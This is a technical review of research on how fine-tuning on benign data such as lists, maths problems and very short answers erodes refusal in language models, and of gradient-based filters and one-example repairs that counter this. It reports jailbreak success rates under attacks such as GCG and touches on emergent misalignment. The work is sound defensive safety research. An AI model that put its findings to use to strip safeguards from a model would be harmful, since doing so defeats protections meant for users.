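The highest-scoring Alpaca examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which led to an attack success rate of 65.8%. The lowest scores matter just as much for building a filter, because a filter would keep those examples. Selecting by low score worked well on Alpaca. On Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than random ones, but the results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

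The ranking failed without the safe answers. When He and colleagues scored examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples led to an ASR of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the highest-scoring ones. On Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples led to an ASR of 47.9%, compared with 4.9% for the highest-scoring ones.

The researchers suspect that something other than harm affects the one-sided score. Subtracting the gradient of safe answers from that of harmful answers to the same requests cancels much of what the two kinds of answer share, as Paulo and colleagues' weighting of answers did. Suppose that gradients have only two components, the first for shared content and the second for complying instead of refusing, with g_harm = (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe = (0.8, −0.6). An example with gradient (1, 0) scores 0.8 on similarity to harm alone, and one with gradient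 (0, 1) scores 0.6. After subtraction, they score 0 and 1.2, so the example that encourages compliance ranks first.

A method that needs less computation compared the model's activations at the end of each response. It found equally damaging examples in Alpaca but was less effective on Dolly, and it ranked the maths problems in GSM8K backwards. Training on the 100 problems it rated riskiest led to an ASR of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 it rated safest.

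Examples that were risky for one model tended to be risky for others, but the gap between them and random examples shrank. The Alpaca examples with the highest gradient scores from Llama 2 7B raised ASR in Llama 2 13B to 61.8%, compared with 28.8% for random examples. The figures were 43.3% and 25.9% in Llama 3 8B, and 48.8% and 34.2% in Gemma 7B.

### Lists, sums and very short answers

Many of the risky examples had a recognisable format. Of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, 45 asked for a list, such as exercises to improve concentration. When the ten harmful reference requests concerned hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions.

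He and colleagues tested these formats. Training on 100 randomly chosen list examples raised ASR to 39.4%, and 100 randomly chosen maths examples raised it to 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for a general random set. When they reformatted the responses in the general set as lists, ASR rose to 55.5%. (The paper describes this as a doubling, but it is more than a fourfold increase.) The prompts had not changed, so the format of the responses accounts for most of the damage.

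One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, and training on lists makes the model more likely to open with the first item than with an apology. The test may also exaggerate the effect, because many AdvBench prompts ask for instructions or a tutorial, which are naturally written as a list of steps. *When Style Breaks Safety* similarly found that models stop refusing requests that match the style of their training data. Testing the same models on harmful requests for essays or emails would show how much training on lists weakens refusal of other kinds of requests.

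Maths matters here because customers often fine-tune models for it. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 random GSM8K problems resulted in an ASR of 41.0% and raised its accuracy on new problems from 18.4% to 21.0%. Training it instead on the 100 problems with the lowest gradient scores resulted in an ASR of 19.4% and an accuracy of 19.2%. This roughly halved the ASR but lost most of the small accuracy gain, although the accuracy differences are close to the variation between runs.

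Bach and colleagues use a simpler signal that needs no harmful or safe reference answers. They measure only the size of each example's gradient, ‖∇ℓ(z)‖, and avoid the examples with the largest. Training Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the Dolly examples with the largest gradients raised ASR from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for randomly selected examples and 5.8% for those with gradients closest to the median size. The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct follow the same pattern.

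The examples with large gradients were mostly classification tasks and questions with very short answers. The researchers divided 10,000 Dolly examples into three groups using Qwen2.5 7B:

| Group | Mean gradient size | Mean loss per token | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradients | 1.35 | 1.67 | 201.7 tokens |
| Medium gradients | 3.89 | 2.33 | 54.6 tokens |
| Large gradients | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 tokens |

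This is compatible with the finding about lists, because He and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, which removed the signal that Bach and colleagues rely on. They did this because their method otherwise favoured short responses. Their top examples still included some very short answers, such as one that names three planets and another that adds two and six. Lists and very short answers both differ from the way a chat model normally starts an answer. Chat models tend to be wordy, and Bach and colleagues attribute the large gradients to this mismatch in format rather than to unusual content.

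Gradient size follows answer length so closely that filtering by length alone might work nearly as well, and measuring length takes almost no computation. Comparing the two filters would show whether the gradient adds useful information.

Bach and colleagues also tested their method over a longer sequence of LoRA fine-tuning, first on Dolly, then on GSM8K, medical questions and reading comprehension. Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the four stages, was 44.2% with all the data, 31.9% with a random 20% of it, 18.3% with the 20% whose gradients were closest to the median in size, and 13.3% with the 20% whose gradients were smallest. Nearly half of the reduction in ASR from choosing medium gradients therefore came from training on less data. Average task accuracy was about the same with medium gradients (46.4%) as with all the data (46.5%), but fell to 44.5% with the smallest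 gradients.

An alternative is gradient clipping, which keeps every example but limits the size of its gradient. On Qwen2.5 7B, clipping lowered average ASR from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selecting examples with medium gradients lowered it to 10.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that particular examples cause the damage, not just large updates. But clipping is a weak test of this because their optimizer, AdamW, already adjusts each update for the recent size of the gradients, which partly undoes the effect of making them all smaller.

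### Does it matter how closely new data resemble the safety data?

The risk from an example may also depend on what the model learned earlier. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, proposed that refusal weakens most when the new data resemble the safety data. Testing this required control of both datasets, so they trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. The safety examples paired prompts from BeaverTails with responses from Llama 2 7B Chat.

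For each later fine-tuning dataset, the researchers aligned models on the safety examples whose activations were most similar to it, on the least similar ones, or on a random set. They then fine-tuned the models on that dataset. This table shows the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI afterwards, for models aligned with 5,000 safety examples. SAMSum is a set of chat conversations with summaries.

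| Model and later dataset | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The effect is small but fairly consistent. The experiments also used 1,000 safety examples and two later datasets chosen to damage safety. Without additional defences, the least similar safety data gave better results than the most similar in 15 of 16 comparisons. Most gaps were only a few points, and a three-point gap is about ten prompts.

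The largest gap in the table, 10.3 points, may partly predate the later fine-tuning. Averaged over the four later datasets, the 13B models aligned on similar examples already gave harmful answers to 16.7% of prompts before that stage, compared with 10.3% for those aligned on dissimilar examples. Some of the similar safety examples may have taught refusal less well.

Leaving out safety examples because they resemble a customer's data would be a mistake. When Hsiung and colleagues aligned the 7B model on all 7,774 examples, it gave harmful answers 32.3% of the time after later training on Alpaca and 29.7% after SAMSum, lower rates than with any of the smaller safety sets. They suggest a more practical way to use similarity, in which a fine-tuning service keeps several aligned models and gives each customer the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's own. The effects they measured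 are probably too small to justify keeping several models for this reason alone.

### Finding a few harmful examples among thousands

Fine-tuning datasets may also contain a few openly harmful examples that moderation tools miss. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding 65 or 97 such examples to about 41,600 ordinary conversations. They also added more than 100 harmful prompts with safe responses, so that a filter could not succeed just by flagging dangerous subjects.

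Comparing the gradients of training examples with those of a harmful answer should reveal which examples weaken refusal. But in a long harmful answer, only a few tokens contain the dangerous details. These tokens produce stronger gradients than the ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones can still outweigh them because there are so many more. The comparison then finds training examples that share the answer's general style.

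Pan and colleagues dealt with this by choosing better reference examples. The Llama Guard classifier picked out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, people removed the false alarms, and the method searched the full dataset for examples with similar gradients. Detection improved by up to 7.5% over the best existing tools. The later version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026), reduces the influence of neutral tokens in both the reference examples and the training data. It also outperforms the best existing detectors, most of which are moderation classifiers.

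This method and He and colleagues' use of safe answers both address the same difficulty, which is that the useful signal is mixed with features common to all text. However, they are used to find different things, and finding hidden harmful examples would not protect a model from 100 harmless lists.

### Filtering a million examples

These methods compute a gradient for every example, which used to limit them to small datasets. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation enough to score all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 instruction dataset. With gradients from Qwen 3 0.6B, the scoring took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

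Their method, SimpleLoRIF, saves time and memory in two main ways. It calculates gradients only for the last four of the model's transformer blocks, so it can skip most of the backward pass. It then compresses the gradient for each layer, which is a large matrix, to 32 × 32 numbers by random projection, and approximates the result as the product of two vectors, u and v, with 32 numbers each. The similarity between two examples is

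s = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

where u′ and v′ belong to the second example and the sum is over layers. This gives the dot product of the two compressed matrices while storing only 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

The researchers compared every Tulu 3 example with 43,469 unsafe responses from a dataset called SafeRLHF, which they had grouped into clusters. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest similarity and called the remaining data SafeTulu. As controls, they removed 20% at random, by the ratings of a Qwen 3 8B judge, or by the two-sided score that He and colleagues introduced. After training on each version, they tested the models with GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request. The results are averages over three runs:

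| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Judge | Two-sided score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR for every model. The reduction of "up to 22%" in the abstract is relative, and corresponds to Qwen's fall of 10.7 percentage points. For the 8B model, the advantage over the judge was only 1.7 points, which could be chance. ASR also fell by three to seven points on ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns. Over-refusal on OR-Bench changed by less than four points in either direction, so the models did not achieve this by refusing more in general.

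The comparison with the judge is less informative than it looks. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different parts of the dataset, including maths, code and tables. Reddy and colleagues infer that the judge responds only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that the judge gave nearly all of these examples the lowest harm score, and a random tie-break determined which ones were removed. In that case, the judge had flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, and nearly three-quarters of its removals were random. Removing just 5% of Llama 3.2 1B's training data reduced ASR to 36.3% with the judge and 35.0% with SimpleLoRIF, a difference well within the margin of error. The main advantage of gradients may be that they can still rank examples that a judge scores as equally harmless.

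The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two parts of Tulu 3 that teach safety, including a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe responses, so a refusal may score highly because it concerns the same subject. He and colleagues corrected this weakness by also comparing examples with safe answers, but their two-sided score did worse in this experiment. It uses only the first ten tokens and a single average for all harmful answers, which may have limited it more on a dataset this varied. A developer using SimpleLoRIF could exempt known safety examples from removal, which might improve the results further.

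Other removals match the earlier findings about format less closely. In a set of maths solutions that use Python, examples with error messages were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples as among those kept. The filter was also more likely to remove simple requests for a Python function and word problems that track quantities through a story. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance. They call these patterns suggestive because they did not remove each kind of example separately and retrain.

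Their experiments on emergent misalignment show a limit to screening data in advance. They tested whether the gradients of insecure code examples are closer than those of secure code examples to the gradients of harmful answers on other subjects. In a version of Mistral Small already fine-tuned on the insecure code, they usually were, with a score of 0.865, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the original model, the score was 0.431. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the scores were 0.604 after fine-tuning and 0.552 before. A filter has to work before training, when this signal was close to absent, so data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

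### Does avoiding risky examples keep a model safe?

Guo and colleagues found that it did not when they trained models on the 100 Alpaca examples rated least likely to conflict with safety. Of their two rating methods, the first follows He and colleagues, and the second comes from work by Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) on outlier examples. This table shows ASR on HEx-PHI after training:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Random | Low conflict, first method | Low conflict, second method |
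|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 more safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 more safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting gradients make the loss of safety worse but are not necessary for it. That is a fair reading of these results, but their first method compares examples only with harmful answers. He and colleagues had already found that this comparison could not identify safe examples. In their test, the 100 lowest-ranked examples led to an ASR of 53.1%, close to the 52.7% to 54.6% in this table. When they also compared examples with safe answers, ASR fell to 3.8%. Guo and colleagues' experiment therefore does not show whether adding safe answers to the comparison would protect Llama 3.1.

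The scoring method can't explain why random examples did so much more damage in the newer study. Many of the settings were identical:

| | He and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Training data | 100 from Alpaca | 100 from Alpaca |
| Weights trained | All | All |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Epochs and batch size | 5 and 20 | 5 and 20 |
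| Test prompts | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
| Judge | GPT-3.5, highest score only | GPT-4o mini |
| ASR after random examples | 13.0% | 76.2% |

The difference in models explains part of the gap, since He and colleagues measured an ASR of 25.9% when they trained Llama 3 8B on random Alpaca examples. The test prompts and the judge are the most likely reasons for much of the rest. Running both sets of fine-tuned models through the same test would settle this with little effort.

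The training settings do not explain why these two studies disagree, but they probably explain why both differ so much from Bach and colleagues' results. Bach and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,000 random Dolly examples at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and it reached an ASR of 9.8% on AdvBench. Guo and colleagues used harsher settings with only 100 Dolly examples, and their model reached 66.9% on HEx-PHI. The tests differ here too, but thirty times as much data seems to have done much less damage. Guo and colleagues cite Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), who argue that aggressive optimization settings play a large part in destabilizing safety.

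Other results from Guo and colleagues support that argument. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples lowered the original model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A customer who checked the model's general performance would probably reject those settings. LoRA training on 100 examples did not weaken refusal and left MMLU at 68.2%. With 5,000 Alpaca examples, however, LoRA raised ASR to 44.8%, while MMLU was still 65.3%. A customer could easily miss this damage because the model still seems to work well.

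Choosing examples is probably most useful when training is gentle enough that a typical example does little harm. Bach and colleagues' LoRA results fit this, since choosing examples with medium gradients cut the attack success rate by more than half. Under harsh settings, even the less risky examples seem to change the model enough to undo much of its refusal, so a developer should correct the learning rate before working on a filter.

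### Why the effects of examples may not add up

A filter that ranks examples one at a time assumes that their effects add up. For very small updates, they do. Suppose that a model takes one gradient step on example a and then one on example b, each with learning rate η. The loss on some refusal t changes by approximately

ΔL_t ≈ −η g_t · (g_a + g_b) + η² [g_tᵀH_b g_a + g_aᵀH_t g_b] + (η² terms for a or b alone)

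where each g is a gradient at the starting weights and each H is the Hessian of the loss on that example. The first term is the sum of the separate effects, and it is all that a gradient-similarity score measures. The terms in square brackets depend on both examples. The step on a changes the gradient that b will produce, and the curvature of the refusal's loss can make the two steps together more damaging than the sum of their separate effects, or less.

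These interactions grow with the square of the learning rate. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ multiplies the first term by 2.5 and the interactions by 6.25. Real optimizers such as AdamW complicate the calculation, but scores computed at the starting weights should still become less reliable as training moves the model further from them.

Similar examples can also reinforce one another. If n gradients each have length 1 and an average pairwise similarity of c, the squared length of their sum is n + n(n − 1)c. For 100 unrelated examples (c = 0) this is 100, and for 100 similar examples (c = 0.5) it is 5,050. The second set would move the weights about seven times as far in a single combined step, even though no example has an unusual gradient.

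Hsiung and colleagues found some evidence in Llama 2 7B Chat that uniform fine-tuning data weakens safety. They clustered Alpaca examples by the model's activations and fine-tuned it on 100 examples from a cluster of list questions. This damaged safety more than fine-tuning on the 100 examples most similar to harmful data, and a uniform group from Dolly had the same effect. They attribute the damage to overfitting on very uniform data, but the list format could also be the cause, since He and colleagues had already found it risky. A cleaner test would compare a uniform set with a varied one while keeping the format and average risk score the same. The question matters in practice because many customers fine-tune on thousands of examples of a single task.

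Removing more data does not always help either. Reddy and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on Tulu 3 with different shares removed, always starting with the examples most similar to unsafe responses:

| Share of Tulu 3 removed | ASR under GCG |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 39.0% |

Increasing the share of examples removed from 20% to 40% cancelled all of the improvement, although the additional examples were still more similar to unsafe responses than most of the dataset. They may have included many safety examples that the filter had misjudged. They may also have become important for refusal only after other examples were removed. Restoring the safety examples and retraining would help to distinguish these explanations. Until then, developers who use such a filter need to test several cut-offs rather than assume that a stricter one is safer.

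Bilevel selection offers a way to judge examples together. SEAL, a 2025 method by Shen, Chen and colleagues, treats the choice of data as one optimization problem inside another. In general form, with a weight wᵢ for each fine-tuning example,

minimize L_safe(θ*(w)) over w, where θ*(w) = argmin Σ wᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

The inner problem trains the model on the weighted examples. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the trained model has a low loss on a separate set of safety examples. An example's weight therefore depends on the rest of the dataset, and two examples that are harmful only in combination could both receive low weights. Solving the problem exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to the weights. According to Reddy and colleagues, SEAL trains a data selector and an additional model that learns only from the fine-tuning data, while SimpleLoRIF needs neither. The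 weights apply only to the dataset for which the selector learned them, so a customer who adds data would have to repeat the process.

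## Why is refusal lost, and recovered, after so few examples?

Training on only 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's attack success rate (ASR) from 6.2% to 75.4%. Repair seems to take even fewer examples. Guo and colleagues took models damaged by 100 harmless examples and trained them on ten safety examples, which reduced ASR to 0%. Fifty safety examples were enough for models damaged by 5,000 harmless ones.

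The results on losing and recovering refusal come from slightly different models. The rise to 75.4% is for the ordinary Instruct model, while the detailed recovery results are for versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 trained on 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples. Those versions started at 0% and also lost much of their refusal, so the same question applies to them.

The number of examples is a poor measure of how much training took place. In the fine-tuning that removed refusal, 100 examples produce 25 weight updates, with batches of 20, five epochs and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The repair used batches of 8 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth as high, so ten examples produce about ten updates. In optimizers such as AdamW, the learning rate largely limits how far a weight can move in one update. On that basis, the repair could move each weight about a twelfth as far as the damage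 could, and less than a hundredth as far when the damage used 5,000 examples and the repair used fifty. The repair therefore probably restored refusal with a much smaller change to the weights, without returning them to where they started.

### Why a small change can matter so much

Guo and colleagues explain the fragility with Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a small change in its weights. If Δ is the change, then

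D(p_θ ‖ p_θ₊Δ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F = E[g gᵀ] and g = ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The eigenvalues of F describe how sensitive the outputs are to weight changes in each direction. If F has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, moving the weights by 0.1 in the first direction changes the outputs by 0.05, while the same move in the second changes them by 0.0005. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

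The researchers estimated F separately for each module in each layer, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the target responses. For comparison, they did the same with 100 science questions from the SciQ dataset and their correct answers. Before any extra safety training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured curvature for refusal and 27.1% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. Refusal therefore depends heavily on a few directions, and an update along them can do disproportionate damage.

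Much of this concentration may arise because refusals are so uniform. Nearly all of them start with the same words, so their gradients should be similar, while the answers to science questions differ. If 100 gradients each have length 1 and an average pairwise similarity of c, with all pairs about equally similar, the largest eigenvalue of their Fisher matrix is (1 + 99c)/100. When c is 0.5, that is 0.505, or about half the sum of all the eigenvalues. Repeating the measurement with another stock sentence as the target would show how much of the concentration is particular to safety.

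Extra safety training lowered the sharpness for refusal by roughly two orders of magnitude in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the output module of the layer's feed-forward block, while sharpness in the middle layers kept falling. For a model trained on SciQ, the same fine-tuning raised last-layer sharpness only about 1.2-fold, but the model's accuracy still fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

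Guo and colleagues conclude that safety depends on a narrow route from recognising harm to producing a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this route near the output. But the rise in sharpness could be a result of lost refusal as well as a cause. They calculate F from fixed refusal targets, so it depends on the probability the model assigns to them. For a token with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own output score is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the square of that gradient grows 2,500-fold, so an 11.2-fold rise is unsurprising in a model that has stopped refusing. This effect doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the location of the change is more informative than its size.

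### What swapping activations shows

The researchers also converted the model's activations on harmful prompts into token scores at each layer. They then subtracted the highest score among a set of compliant openings from the highest among a set of refusals. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

They then replaced the damaged model's activations at the first position of its response with those of the undamaged model, one layer at a time. Replacing the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. The reverse swap made the undamaged model's margin negative.

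The 96.9% is weak evidence that the fault is in the last layer, because nearly any damaged model would produce a similar figure. Only a normalization step and the output matrix come after that layer, so the swap supplies an almost finished answer. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the same kind of swap as the upper limit for recovery.

Guo and colleagues may have placed the fault too close to the output. In their experiment, swapping activations at one position had its main effect at the last layer. But such a swap leaves the activations for the other prompt tokens damaged, and later layers still use them. When Lee and colleagues replaced the activations for every token, refusal in Llama 3.1 8B returned about halfway through the network. The two experiments differ in more than the swap, though, because Lee and colleagues' models had undergone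 harmful fine-tuning with LoRA.

### LoRA and sharpness-aware training

If sharp directions make refusal fragile, then training that restricts the weight changes or seeks flat regions should help. Guo and colleagues tested LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). In its general form, sharpness-aware training solves

minimize over θ: max L(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change ε. The adaptive version scales that change to the size of each weight. These are ASRs on HEx-PHI for the ordinary Instruct models, averaged over two seeds:

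| Model and training method | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ASAM | 6.2% | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ASAM | 7.3% | 32.7% | 60.3% |

LoRA helped much more than ASAM. With 100 examples, ASAM roughly halved the damage in Qwen but reduced it only modestly in Llama. With 5,000, ASAM helped neither model much, while LoRA protected Llama less than before but still protected Qwen well. Guo and colleagues suggest that both methods limit early changes near the output, and that many small changes eventually add up to the same damage. ASAM may have helped little partly because it flattens the loss on the Alpaca examples, which need not flatten the loss on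 refusals.

A model can also lose refusal that it learned through direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than SFT. The ASR of a DPO-aligned Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and to 67.9% after 5,000.

Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples also damaged the models' general ability. The ordinary Llama model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Such a model had little general ability left to lose, so it is weak evidence that fifty safety examples can restore refusal without harming that ability. The LoRA results are better evidence. The Llama version with 256 extra safety examples scored 64.5% on MMLU before the fifty-example repair and 65.6% afterwards.

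### The first few tokens

A short repair may work because refusal depends mostly on how a response begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat started 96.1% of its answers to harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also measured the KL divergence between aligned models and their base versions at each token of harmful answers. It was much larger at the first few tokens than later, so alignment had mainly changed the start of the response.

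Base models that had no safety training became much safer when the researchers supplied those opening words:

| Opening words supplied | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Guo and colleagues made Llama models start their responses with words such as "I'm sorry". In models damaged by fine-tuning, this cut ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. It also lowered ASR in the base models, which had no refusal training to preserve. A model doesn't need safety training to know how an apology usually continues. This weakens their argument that safety knowledge must have survived fine-tuning because the opening words add none.

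Fine-tuning also has its largest effect on the first tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradients and the resulting changes were all greatest for those tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. A similar pattern appears in models that write out their reasoning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) finds that redirecting a few early reasoning steps is usually enough to keep the later ones safe.

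### Why later tokens learn less

Alignment mainly affects the first words of a refusal, even though the training pairs contain whole refusals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the base model, which can already predict the rest of a refusal fairly well once it has begun. A token with probability p contributes a gradient proportional to 1 − p at its own output score, so an unlikely first word (p = 0.01) contributes 0.99 and a predictable later one (p = 0.9) only 0.1.

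The proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, so the effect should be real but weaker than in the proof.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also argue that the training signal weakens along the response. They add that early tokens receive a stronger signal because all later tokens depend on them. Safety training is therefore incomplete at later positions, where the model keeps many of its old preferences.

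To find these positions, they count "base-favored tokens", which are more likely under the base model than under the aligned model. On harmful prompts with a harmful start to the response, there were about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards. On ordinary prompts, the counts were 30 and 25. This is a doubtful measure of unfinished learning. Probabilities sum to one, so any training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and so base-favored. The count is also highest at the start, where alignment changed the model most. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

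Their training experiment is more persuasive. It penalizes the 100 most base-favored tokens in harmful contexts while the model learns to imitate a teacher, whose output scores are

teacher = 1.2 × aligned − 0.2 × base

The weight above 1 exaggerates the changes made by alignment. Bach and colleagues then fine-tuned the treated models on Dolly with LoRA and measured the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench. With the treatment, the rate was 12.3% rather than 25.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 13.8% rather than 24.7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

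For Llama 2 7B Chat, the treatment reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning from 21.4% to 4.4%. A simpler method from Qi and colleagues did equally well by adding training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. People rarely write such examples, so ordinary safety data contain few cases of stopping partway through an answer. This gap in the data may be the main reason for incomplete learning at later positions.

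Other training methods can also reduce the gap. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100. The model may have an internal signal of harm at these positions that does not lead it to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that this signal grows stronger as a harmful response continues, but is clear only if the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

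### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the repair to one example. They started with 256 harmful requests from 11 categories and had Llama 2 7B Chat write the refusals. A bilevel method then chose among them. Its inner problem fine-tunes the damaged model on the selected data, and its outer problem selects data to minimize

D(original ‖ repaired) on harmful prompts + D(damaged ‖ repaired) on task prompts + a penalty on the selection weights

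Here D is again the KL divergence. The repaired model should respond to harmful requests as it did before fine-tuning, while keeping what it learned about the customer's task. The method chose a question about bypassing system security checks, with a two-sentence answer that declines and tells the user to follow security guidelines. Training on it for ten epochs gave these ASRs on HEx-PHI:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B: damaged → repaired | Mistral 7B: damaged → repaired | Qwen2.5 7B: damaged → repaired |
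|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 18.5% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| ASR before any fine-tuning | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |

All three models ended slightly safer than they began, but only Llama of the three reached 0%. GPT-4.1 also returned to 0%, although OpenAI's service required at least ten examples. The open models' performance on the customer's task hardly changed.

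The choice of example mattered less than the elaborate selection method suggests. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat had an attack success rate of 95.2%. A single refusal about illegal activity lowered it to 0.6%, and the least effective example, about malware, lowered it to 16.4%. Three refusals of very general requests, such as how to cause damage, lowered it to 0.3% or less.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the directions of the gradients. They compared the gradients from one refusal with those from all 256 and found that the main directions overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means they coincide. Training on one refusal should therefore change the model in much the same way as training on many. As with the Fisher results, similar wording probably accounts for some of the overlap.

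### Do the examples store refusal or reactivate it?

One short answer about security checks can't contain what a model needs to refuse requests about fraud, weapons and child abuse, so most of that ability must already be in the damaged model. The final attack success rates (ASRs) support this, since the same example brought each model close to its original rate. If the example had taught a new habit of refusing, there would be less reason for Mistral to remain the least safe and Llama the safest.

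Zhang and colleagues' method selected an even stranger example from Anthropic's HH dataset, in which the prompt "Tell me something bad" gets the reply that the model doesn't understand the question. That isn't really a refusal, but training on it reduced the attack success rate from above 95% to 0% in both Llama models. It seems to have acted as a cue to stop complying.

A damaged model's surviving ability to recognise harm may not have come from safety training. Lee and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could still separate harmful from harmless prompts using the damaged model's activations. But the classifier worked almost as well on base models with no safety training (0.907 to 0.944, where 1 is perfect) as on their aligned versions (0.946 to 0.976). Much of the ability to recognise harm therefore comes from pretraining. Safety examples, in both the original alignment and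 the repair, may mostly teach the model to act on what it recognises.

Attempts to restore refusal without retraining give mixed evidence about what survives fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes the direction that controls refusal in the original model's activations and builds it into the fine-tuned weights at the layer that carries refusal after fine-tuning. This layer can differ from the original one. However, Lee and colleagues recovered little refusal in Llama 3.1 8B when they added the original direction back.

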